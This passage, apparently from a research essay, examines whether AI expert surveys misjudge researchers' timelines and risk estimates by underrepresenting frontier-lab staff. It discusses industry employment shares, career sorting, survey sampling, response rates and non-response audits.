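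A first academic job is often a temporary postdoctoral post, so Miserocchi and colleagues looked at where people worked three years after graduating. Among computer science PhDs, 39% of 2005 graduates were in industry by then, compared with 53% of 2020 graduates. Some of the people who became academics in 2024 may likewise be working at companies by 2027.

### Why *w* can be a few percent or a majority

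These sources give very different values for the share of researchers in companies, mainly because they count different people and different employers.

| People counted | What counts as a company | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US authors whose main field is AI, 2019 (Akcigit and colleagues) | Any main employer outside higher education | 68% |
| New AI PhDs in the US and Canada, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | First job in industry | 63% |
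| Computer science authors with a 2020 PhD (Miserocchi and colleagues) | Any industry job three years later | 53% |
| The same authors | Six large technology firms | 11% |

A count that reads employers from recent papers would tend to give a lower figure, because it misses company researchers who have stopped publishing.

None of these sources counts frontier-lab staff separately. Of the six firms, Field and colleagues class only Alphabet and Meta as frontier labs, and many researchers at both do other work. The six do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A few percent is a reasonable guess for the frontier labs' share around 2020, but they have grown much larger since, and the Census-linked data end in 2021.

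People who work for both a university and a company are hard to classify. Akcigit and colleagues classify each person by the job that pays most, so a professor who earns more from a part-time post at Google than from a university counts as working in industry. In 2017–2021, 11.5% of AI researchers whose main job was in academia had a second job, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. If all of those second jobs were in companies, and everyone who held one counted as industry, the share in industry would rise from 68% to about 72%. Consulting income mostly doesn't appear in payroll records, so the true overlap is larger. Miserocchi and colleagues use the main employer on a person's online profile, while studies based on papers depend on which affiliation the author chooses to list.

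None of these datasets records what anyone believes about AI, so they can supply *w* but not the belief gap. The gap has to come from another source, and it must refer to the same group of people as *w*. Suppose 3% of researchers work at frontier labs and expect HLMI 15 years earlier than academics do, while another 65% work elsewhere in industry and expect it two years earlier. The academic average is then 1.75 years later than the field's (0.03 × 15 + 0.65 × 2). Applying the frontier labs' 15-year gap to everyone in industry would give 10.2 years, almost six times the correct figure.

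## Whether beliefs about AI influence where researchers work

Payroll records can show that a researcher moved from a university to a company, but not whether that researcher expected HLMI sooner than the colleagues who stayed. If company researchers have shorter timelines, some may have held them before joining and others may have adopted them afterwards.

A survey of academics misses the field's average forecast by the same amount whether lab researchers chose their jobs because of their beliefs or formed those beliefs on the job, but the two explanations have different consequences as more people move to labs. Suppose 100 academics who expect HLMI in 2050 join frontier labs. If they keep that view, the field's average doesn't change. If working at a lab persuades them that 2035 is more likely, the field's average becomes earlier, while the academic average may not change.

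### Three explanations for a belief gap

Besides career sorting, exposure at work could produce a belief gap. Lab staff see unreleased models, may use stronger tools than the public has, and talk every day with people who take short timelines seriously.

A *motivated belief* is one that a person holds partly because it is comfortable or profitable. Someone who has given up a university career to join an AI company may find it easier to think that HLMI is close, because that would make their work important and the company's shares valuable.

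The explanations make different predictions about the same person at different times.

| Explanation | Before the move | After joining a lab | After leaving the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career sorting | Future movers already have shorter timelines than colleagues who will stay | Their timelines change no more than other people's | No particular change |
| Exposure effect | No difference | Timelines shorten, most of all among staff who see the strongest models | The change lasts, and outsiders catch up as the evidence becomes public |
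| Motivated belief | No difference until the person wants or accepts the job | Timelines shorten, most of all among staff with the most to gain | The change fades as the person's stake in the company ends |

Motivated belief could bias risk estimates in either direction. A lab researcher might settle on a low estimate to feel at ease with the work, or on a high one because it makes having careful people there seem vital.

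Comparing a researcher's survey answers from before and after a job change can also mislead. A new model might convince an academic in March that HLMI is near, and the academic might then join a lab in September. A survey from the previous year would record an ordinary timeline, and a survey after the move would record a shorter one. The change would look like an exposure effect, even though it happened before the academic joined the lab.

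### Reasons researchers give for their choices

Researchers often give reasons other than timelines for their moves. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) describes leaving a postdoctoral post at Berkeley for Anthropic, mostly to find a field with more opportunities for young people than theoretical physics. This is an ordinary career motive, but it is partly related to beliefs about AI, since a field offers young people more if it is going to keep growing.

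Surveys about careers don't always ask about employers. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a study of AI researchers' immigration preferences, cites a survey by Aiken and colleagues of PhD students at top-ranking American AI universities. The students most often chose a doctoral programme in the United States for the quality of the education and future job opportunities. Those answers explain why they chose the country, but not why a graduate would then choose Google over a university.

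Believing in short timelines could attract people to labs even if the pay were equal. People who expect HLMI soon tend to think that models similar to today's largest will achieve it, and such models are harder to work on in a university. A student who wants to influence the outcome therefore has a reason to join a lab.

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) answers worries of this kind among AI doctoral students at MIT, who ask how they can contribute outside a frontier lab and how they can start a five-year degree when the world may change so much before they finish. Isola accepts that change may be fast but argues for staying, because public work may do more to shape the future than secret work, doctoral students can change direction as the frontier of knowledge moves, and changes forecast to take *N* years might take 10*N*. A student can therefore expect AI to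 advance quickly and still have good reasons to remain in academia.

Some people expect AGI soon but still make conventional career plans. In June 2026, the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave a talk at Stanford prompted by a conversation with a very able graduate student. According to an abridged transcript, Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), the student thought AGI might arrive within three years, but a few minutes later described a plan to finish the PhD in a few years, take a postdoctoral post and then apply for faculty jobs.

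Sohl-Dickstein considered this a contradiction and told the audience to match their career plans to their beliefs. But the student had said only that AGI *might* come within three years. Someone who gives that a 30% chance still sees a 70% chance of needing a career afterwards, and a faculty job could be a sensible plan for that case. A short timeline influences people's careers less when they are unsure of it.

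One student's case can't show how common this is. Anecdotes are also likely to exaggerate the influence of belief, because a student who abandons a degree over AGI is more likely to be written about than one who finishes it.

Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs, which is the most direct testimony for career sorting. But they were describing other people's motives, and the interviewers spoke to each participant only once. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part, ten of whom came through personal networks and recommendations. People with a strong interest in the subject may have been more likely to accept.

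### Young mathematicians and academic careers

Career expectations can change quickly while AI is advancing. In autumn 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly in pure mathematics, at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They asked whether the probability of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the previous couple of months. Of the 266 who answered, 69.9% said it had fallen.

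This figure doesn't measure moves to AI labs, because the respondents work in another field and were asked about their chance of staying, not where they might go instead. The question also recorded only the direction of the change, so a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. It didn't ask whether AI was the cause, although that is the natural reading given the rest of the survey.

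The sample itself has a selection problem. The three organisers, all at MIT, asked colleagues elsewhere to forward the form to their departments, and it spread by word of mouth and conference group chats. People upset about AI may have been keener to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous data collection. They also note that almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions.

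The written comments suggest why some respondents might leave. They worried that universities would hire fewer mathematicians, that funding would shrink, and that the work would be less enjoyable if AI found the proofs. One was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk and confident they could make a difference. Another thought AI would probably force them to change careers eventually but planned to ignore this for now.

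Most of these are reasons to leave a university rather than reasons to join a lab, but similar reasons could still cause career sorting in AI research. If doctoral students with short timelines expected academic jobs to lose value, they would leave universities more often than their colleagues, even if they didn't find frontier labs especially attractive. Some would go to labs and others to banks or start-ups, and a survey of academics would miss them all.

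### Evidence that working at a lab changes beliefs

Field and colleagues asked participants whether they saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research. Most of the frontier-lab researchers did, but the academics varied more in their answers, and several named major obstacles. Participants also tended to say that colleagues at similar institutions agreed with them. Any of the three explanations could produce this pattern. Conformity could too, and it would be an exposure effect that involves no new evidence about AI.

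The sample included four people who had left frontier labs, and their views were mixed. Former staff are a useful but imperfect comparison. They have inside knowledge of a lab and no longer depend on it for a salary, but they may still own shares. They also chose to leave, and some may have done so because they had stopped believing in the lab's work.

Using stronger tools may also cause an exposure effect. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains. Their experience may have convinced them of AI's value, but people who already expected a lot from AI may also have used it more.

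In METR's survey, its own employees reported the smallest productivity gains from AI of any group. An earlier METR experiment had found that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing this result made its employees' estimates more accurate. If so, using AI tools and studying their measured effects can shift beliefs in opposite directions. The survey provides limited evidence about the belief gap because it asked about productivity rather than timelines, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

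Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more concerned because they have seen more evidence. Career sorting could also explain the pattern if many of them joined early, when a person needed unusual beliefs to work at an AI lab at all. The remark fits less well with the idea that lab staff lower their risk estimates to protect their own interests, since senior staff usually have the most at stake. But it is one employee's impression, and Marks gave no figures.

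### Worry and resignations inside the labs

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 worked at other companies. People continued to sign, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

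These numbers show that many people at the labs, including some of the most powerful, think the world may need to slow AI development. Anthropic's 533 signatures can't be converted into the percentage of employees who hold this view, because the list doesn't include how many employees saw the statement and could have signed it. The signatories also include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so not all of them are researchers.

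Signing doesn't reveal a person's risk estimate either. The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% might sign because preparing seems prudent, while someone who puts it at 50% might refuse because the text asks for too little. Employers' attitudes can also affect who signs. OpenAI responded with a supportive statement of its own, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so its employees did not have to defy the company to sign.

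Even with a complete staff list, the same number of signatures could come from workforces with very different beliefs. If 500 of a lab's 2,000 employees signed, 600 employees might be worried, with 60% of them signing along with 10% of the other 1,400. Or only 200 might be worried, with 70% of them signing along with 20% of the other 1,800. The list also offers no comparison with academics, because the signatories are company employees.

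Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was among those who signed in July. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Coxon, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race. If that is right, the average beliefs of researchers differ from lab to lab, and the belief gap depends on which labs a study includes.

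Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, but he stayed at the company. Others had left earlier over risk, including the OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who warned that competition pushes every lab to speed up even if one of them wants to be responsible (Fortune, 2025). People with access to the same technology can still disagree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast development can safely go.

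Public resignations are a poor guide to how many people avoid labs because they worry about AI risk. Researchers who leave quietly and academics who turn down lab offers get no news coverage.

### A group selected for its beliefs

A small survey shows how far selection on belief can shift an average. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates that the organisers later published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The 2022 ESPAI respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI. The questions differed, and the one for summit attendees wasn't limited to AI, but a large difference is unsurprising because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and those who think AGI is far away have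 less reason to work on it now.

One critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and had then recommended memos arguing for those ideas. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This reply addresses the memos' influence on the answers, but not how attendees were selected. The 25% fairly summarises what these 59 people thought, but it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

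### A study that could separate the explanations

Separating the explanations requires a record of both beliefs and job moves for the same people. Since most career sorting seems to happen at the first job, a good study would enrol AI doctoral students well before they graduate, and preferably before any internship at a lab. Every few months, the researchers would ask them for a timeline and a risk estimate, using the same wording each time. They would also record which offers the students received and accepted, and how many shares and how much access to unreleased models came with each job. They would need personal contact details to keep following participants who joined a company and stopped publishing.

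Suppose that the students who later join labs initially give an average date of 2042, while those who later take academic posts give 2048. Career sorting predicts a gap like this before anyone starts work. Two years after graduation, the lab group gives 2034 and the academic group 2045, so the gap has grown from six years to 11. The lab group's average moved eight years earlier, and the academic group's moved three. Subtracting the academics' three-year shift removes the effect of public news that reached both groups, which leaves five years.

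A few hundred participants could be enough for the study. If 50 joined frontier labs and 300 went into academia, and individual changes in timelines had a standard deviation of ten years, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an extra shift of a little over four years. Detecting a two-year shift would take a much larger sample.

A more rigorous study would use luck in hiring, but it would need far more people. It could compare the timelines of authors whose papers a conference narrowly accepted with those of authors whose papers it narrowly rejected, because Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance makes a move to a large technology firm slightly more likely. If acceptance adds four percentage points to the chance of moving, and moving shortens a person's timeline by five years, the accepted authors' average timeline would be only 0.2 years shorter than the rejected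 authors'. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 people in each group.

To distinguish an exposure effect from motivated belief, researchers need to compare people who differ in what they see and what they stand to gain. Outside testers may have access to a company's unreleased models without owning its shares, while many sales staff own shares but don't see those models. If only the testers' timelines shorten, the evidence they saw is the more likely cause, and if only the sales staff's timelines shorten, motivated belief is more likely.

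Model releases offer another test. If lab staff have shorter timelines because they have already seen a powerful model, the gap should narrow once the public can use that model. If the gap stayed just as wide after every release, private evidence would be a less convincing explanation.

Existing projects could supply some of this before-and-after data with little extra work. LEAP already surveys its experts repeatedly, and some of them will presumably change employer. METR wants to survey the same participants again and wants similar surveys run inside major AI companies. Adding a question about timelines and recording job changes would provide answers from before and after the move for at least a few of the people who change jobs.

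## Who is invited to AI expert surveys and who answers

Most evidence about what AI researchers believe currently comes from surveys. Organisers draw up a list of people, write to them and analyse the replies. Researchers at frontier labs can be missing from the results because they weren't on the list or because they didn't reply. Organisers can partly check for bias from non-response by looking up the people who didn't reply, but this check misses anyone who was never on the list.

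### Lists of authors

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The previous round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML authors, and a random half of them because the team split the addresses with another survey team. Widening the list hardly changed the HLMI forecast. NeurIPS and ICML authors made up 58% of the 2023 participants, and their forecast was within about three months of the other participants'.

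The choice among leading venues therefore seems unimportant for the headline year. But all six miss researchers who don't publish.

Using a single year of publications makes the problem worse. At the publication rates that Akcigit and colleagues found, a list of everyone who published anything in one year would include about 35% of the people who had moved to industry and 65% of similar people who had stayed in universities. If publishing in one year had no bearing on publishing in the next, a four-year list would include 82% of the movers and nearly all of the academics. Some people stop publishing for good, so the four-year list would include fewer than 82% of the movers, but still many more than the one-year list.

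Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also used one year of publications for *Forecasting AI Progress*. In September 2019 they wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. The delay between publication and invitation helps a little, because someone who published from a university in 2018 and joined a lab in early 2019 was still on the list. If that person then published nothing, they would not have been on a list drawn up a year later.

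The same team wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Recontacting past respondents is one of the few ways to reach researchers who stopped publishing after joining a lab. However, only 84 people replied, and the team could match just 49 of them to usable forecasts from 2016, too few to say much about those who had changed employer in between.

For their survey *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London used a much longer list. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers on the arXiv repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. They chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies use it. Researchers can post a paper there without submitting it to a conference. The list would include someone who posted in 2020 and then joined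 a lab, but not a lab employee who had posted nothing for more than four years.

Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that 68% of American AI researchers worked in industry by 2019. The figures cover different countries and define researchers differently, but the gap is so wide that company researchers were probably underrepresented on the invitation list, less likely to reply, or both.

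AI Impacts objects in its FAQ that the population for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was "selected by the authors and not transparent". The published method doesn't support much of this criticism. The researchers chose four subject categories and a date range, drew names at random, and reported the number of people at each stage. They do call their approach "purposive, convenience sampling", which accurately describes their choice of repository. ESPAI's organisers made a similar choice when they picked six venues.

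### Conferences, societies and citation rankings

Other surveys start from lists that don't depend so directly on recent papers. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom approached four groups:

- 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 111 participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI and its risks
- about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
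- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

A researcher can attend a conference without publishing, so attendance lists could include lab staff whose work is secret. But attendance also depends on who finds the subject interesting enough to travel for, and the people who ran the survey had organised or hosted the conferences. The Greek association accepts only published researchers, and a national society can't represent a field whose largest companies are elsewhere.

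The citation ranking has the unusual advantage that a famous scientist who joins a lab and stops publishing can stay in the top 100 for years, because old papers keep collecting citations. But someone who joins a lab straight after a doctorate has almost no chance of making the list, and most career sorting seems to happen at the first job. This problem was still hypothetical in 2012 and 2013, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. A team that used the same ranking today would reach some of the labs' senior scientists but very few of the people who work for them.

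The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues report 475 respondents. Lab employees can belong to a society without publishing, so this approach could reach people whom ESPAI misses. But researchers often join societies to present at conferences and follow academic news, and those who have stopped doing both have less reason to stay members or answer the society's emails.

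No list of all AI experts exists, so the Pew Research Center looked for them among authors and presenters at AI conferences, and 1,013 people took part. Including presenters helps because companies send people to give talks about products and policy as well as papers. A lab researcher who neither publishes nor speaks in public would still be missing. Without a full list, nobody can tell what share of experts Pew reached or how those it missed differ from those it reached.

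All these lists depend on a public sign of expertise, such as a paper, a talk, a membership or a citation count. Many people at frontier labs don't need any of these to do their jobs.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

ESPAI has unusually detailed records of how its list shrank. Grace and colleagues give these figures for 2023.

| Stage | People left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Name collected from a publication | about 21,800 | |
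| Email address found | 20,066 | about 1,700 |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 1,607 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15,189 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 492 |
| Finished | 2,650 | 128 |

The usual response rate of 15% compares the 2,778 with the 18,459 working addresses. Measured against all the names, it is just under 13%.

Losing 3,300 people because they had no working address may have biased the sample. Papers often print a university address, which can stop working when the author leaves. The team also searched other papers and sources for addresses, which would have recovered some of these people, but a researcher who moved to a company and stopped publishing is harder to trace than one who stayed at the same university. Grace and colleagues don't say where the people whose addresses failed worked.

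By far the largest loss came from people who never opened the survey, and the organisers tried several ways to reduce it. They first tested payment by offering $50, or a donation of the same value, to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment works out at almost $190 an hour. That is a lot for a doctoral student but much less tempting for someone on a frontier lab's salary. Paying everyone the same amount could therefore raise the response rate while skewing the sample towards universities.

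The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about extinction would have no special reason to accept or refuse. But it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, and links to earlier rounds. Anyone who knew AI Impacts or followed the links could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

AI Impacts doubts that this recognition had much effect. In 2022 it tested invitations with different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in replies. AI Impacts calls the test informal because it changed other parts of the email at the same time and sent only small batches.

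Those batches also show how much reminders matter. The versions with different logos each drew replies from 8 to 9% of recipients, compared with about 17% after several reminders. In 2023 most people received an announcement on October 10, an invitation on October 15 and four reminders over the following eight days, before the survey closed on October 24. A researcher with a deadline that week could easily have missed it for reasons unrelated to their views on AI.

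AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. It described the results as "coming soon" in its FAQ, which it wrote around October 2025, when the 2023 results appeared in a journal.

### Comparing response rates

Response rates from different surveys can look more different than they are, because organisers count different things. AI Impacts contrasts its own 15% with a rate of 4% for the University College London survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the same survey. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4% counts only completed answers kept for analysis.

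| Survey | Invited | Started or replied | Kept for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 18,459 | 3,270 (18%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 296 (11%) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 (8%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 (31%) | 170 (31%) |

ESPAI had a higher response rate than the London survey on either count, which isn't surprising, since O'Donovan and colleagues didn't pay respondents and sent only two reminders. The ESPAI rate also leaves out addresses that didn't work, while the London rate counts every address the team wrote to.

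Zhang and colleagues had a slightly higher response rate than ESPAI but lost far more respondents afterwards. Of their 524 respondents, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, and the team excluded another 14 whose answers made no sense as probabilities or numbers. A technical fault had left some questions out of part of the survey, and a corrected version went out only in March 2020. The forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 therefore comes from about one in nine of the people invited. *Skilled and Mobile*, which reports other answers from the same survey, gives the response rate as 17% because it counts 3,030 people as contacted, including respondents from 2016.

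Müller and Bostrom's survey had the highest response rate in the table, but this does not rule out bias, because the rate varied between groups. It was 65% for the AGI conferences, 49% for the philosophy conference, 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. The invitation named both organisers and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, and people who had attended their conferences knew who was writing.

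The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Its median date for HLMI was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The combined median was also 2040, and it would probably have been later if all four groups had responded at the same rate.

Grace and colleagues compare their 15% response rate with Hamilton's analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The comparison shows that the organisers did reasonably well at getting responses, but not that the 85% who didn't respond agree with the 15% who did.

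### Who replied to ESPAI

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citations, and workplace (industry or academia). The groups differed most in workplace. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

The 61% is the share of respondents who worked in industry divided by the share of non-respondents who did. If 30% of the non-respondents worked in industry, then about 18% of the respondents did. With an overall response rate of 15%, that means about 10% of the industry researchers replied, compared with 17% of everyone else. At those shares, sampling error could put the true ratio between about 48% and 78%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

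About one in ten authors with at least 1,000 citations replied, which is 69% of the rate for everyone contacted. People in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and women at about two thirds of it, although women were only around a tenth of both those contacted and those who replied.

Region is a useful test of response bias because it is linked to opinion. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up 39% of those who gave an HLMI forecast and had a known region, so if they replied at 84% of the base rate, they would be about 46% of the people invited. Raising their share by those seven points would move the average timeline about 0.8 years earlier. So even when groups differ clearly in response rate and widely in opinion, the average may shift by less than a year. AI Impacts points out that this bias makes ESPAI's forecasts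 later and its risk estimates lower, the opposite of what the survey's critics usually suspect.

The shortfall of industry researchers could matter in the same way if their views differ from academics'. Even a larger sample wouldn't show how often frontier-lab staff replied, because the audit's "industry" category groups them with researchers at banks and carmakers, and Grace and colleagues don't report separate figures for the labs. The 61% is consistent with frontier-lab staff replying more often than other company researchers or hardly at all.

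### Why the 2019 audit looks different

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on their survey, comparing all their respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. The pattern looked different at first sight. Academics were clearly over-represented, but industry researchers didn't seem to be under-represented.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
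| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Total of the two | 115% | 104% |

The totals exceed 100% because some people work in both academia and industry. For example, a professor may spend two days a week at a company, or a doctoral student may list an internship. At least 15% of respondents and at least 4% of non-respondents must have had both kinds of affiliation.

This overlap hides the shortage of company researchers among respondents. If 80% of respondents work in academia, 20% have no academic post, compared with 32% of non-respondents. Most of these people presumably work only in industry, although a few may work in government or at nonprofits. People without an academic post were 63% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, very close to ESPAI's 61%.

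The two audits therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. In both surveys, the share of people working only outside universities was more than a third lower among respondents than among those invited. The 2019 respondents included more people who worked in both universities and industry, which brought the industry share back up.

In a study of career sorting, a professor with a part-time company post is a poor substitute for a full-time industry researcher. The professor has not left academia, and may have chosen the arrangement to avoid leaving. If researchers with the shortest timelines tend to join labs full time, counting the professor as an industry respondent makes the sample look more balanced than it is.

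Students account for part of the overrepresentation of academics among respondents. People enrolled in a PhD made up 33% of respondents and 20% of non-respondents. Respondents also had a lower average h-index, a measure that combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them. But working in academia still predicted a reply when Zhang and colleagues put all these traits into one regression. *Skilled and Mobile* calls this overrepresentation of academics a common response bias in surveys of AI talent.

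It isn't known why company researchers reply less often than academics. Academics may be more willing to help with other people's research, or may find $50 more attractive when a survey pays. Company researchers may have less time, or employers who discourage them from talking about future AI. A general dislike of surveys wouldn't distort the answers of the company researchers who do reply, but being busy might, if the busiest are those who think HLMI is close.

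### The dispute over non-response

Critics of ESPAI say that its 15% response rate leaves room for a very large bias, and arithmetically they are right. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the non-respondents agreed, to 94%, if all of them did.

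Neither extreme is likely, but a smaller difference between respondents and non-respondents could also change the result. The median would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents gave an answer of 5% or higher. A gap of ten percentage points between the two groups in the share giving such answers would be enough.

AI Impacts responds to the concern about response bias mainly with evidence of how people behaved after opening the survey. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, and on average 96% of people who saw a normal question answered it. If the questions about extinction had put off many sceptics, more people should have left when they reached them.

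AI Impacts also considers a worst case in which the 5% who left early were the 5% least worried about AI, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering any questions. They could see only the first three pages before the survey required an answer, and extinction first came up on the third. Even if all 492 of them left out of disagreement, they are few compared with the 2,778 who stayed.

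This is good evidence against bias from people dropping out, but much weaker evidence about the 15,189 people who never opened the survey, more than four fifths of those contacted. AI Impacts argues that if many people had stayed away because they expected questions on extinction, others would have left when they reached those questions. That is reasonable for people put off by the subject, but it doesn't apply to people who stayed away because they were busy or because their employer would have disapproved.

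AI Impacts' other main argument is that ESPAI's risk estimate doesn't fall when respondents who have thought more about AI's social effects are excluded. It should fall if the survey had attracted mostly researchers who worry about AI. Among those who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", which roughly limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

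This rules out the simplest version of the criticism, that the median was 5% only because so many people took part out of worry. But many people answer exactly 5%, so the median can stay there while other answers shift, and too many worried respondents could still raise the mean. The test also removes only people who took part because they were worried, and doesn't account for those who declined because they weren't.

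### Asking the people who didn't answer

Müller and Bostrom feared that people who considered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would ignore their questionnaire. To check, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the list of most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. They found no sign in the three replies they received that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

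Three answers are almost no evidence. Suppose 70% of all non-respondents expected HLMI later than the typical respondent did. A random three of them would still include two or three people with earlier dates about 22% of the time. Individual answers also varied widely. Among the most cited authors, the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI had a standard deviation of 110 years. The three also weren't a random sample of non-respondents, since the other 25 ignored the personal email too. People who answer a second request may have more in common with the first respondents than with those who never reply.

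In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of people a link where they could quickly explain why they didn't want to take part in its survey, and 12 did. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions. One complained that the survey helps those who want to slow AI down, and the other that it draws attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems.

AI Impacts suggests on this basis that opinion might explain something like 10% of refusals, though it thinks even this is unlikely. Twelve volunteers are too few to support any particular percentage. But if 10% of the non-respondents would have put the risk at zero, and the rest resemble the respondents, 53% of everyone contacted would still give at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%, by a small margin.

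### Opinions linked to workplace

Nearly all of this argument is about whether ESPAI exaggerates worry about extinction. Career sorting may also cause surveys to miss people at the labs who expect HLMI soon, and AI Impacts' tests could all show no problem even if it did.

Suppose the 18,459 people contacted included 1,000 frontier-lab researchers, half of whom expected HLMI by 2035. If those 500 were so busy with work that only 5% of them replied, while 15% of the other 500 did, the survey would receive 25 answers from the first group and 75 from the second. A quarter of the lab researchers who answered would expect HLMI by 2035, compared with half of those contacted.

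All 100 might finish the survey, so the completion rate would not reveal the bias. The test on people who had thought little about the subject wouldn't reveal it either, because it excludes researchers who have thought about HLMI a good deal, and those who have decided it is a few years away probably have. An audit of workplaces would show that too few lab researchers had replied, but not that those who didn't reply had shorter timelines than those who did. Giving each lab respondent more weight would not correct the result, because the respondents' timelines would still be longer than those of the missing researchers.

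In this example, the missing answers have little effect on the overall average. If the first group had replied at the same rate as the second, the survey would have had 50 answers in addition to its 2,778. Even if each were 15 years earlier than the average, they would move it by only about three months. They would have a much larger effect on a comparison between academics and lab researchers, because they would make up a third of all the lab answers.

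AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to respond and measuring the effect. Doing this among lab staff would be a fair test for opinions linked to workplace. Organisers could offer $50 to a random half and $500 to the rest. If the larger sum brought in many more people and their timelines were no different, busy researchers probably think much like their colleagues. If the extra respondents expected HLMI sooner, those who turned down even $500 might expect it sooner still. The test would reach only people on the invitation list, so it could not show what the labs' unpublished researchers believe.

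## How far academic and industry researchers differ in their answers

Company researchers reply to surveys less often than academics do, but this distorts the results only if the two groups hold different views. The surveys that compare them have found mostly small differences, though their samples were often too small to rule out large differences.

### Good and bad outcomes

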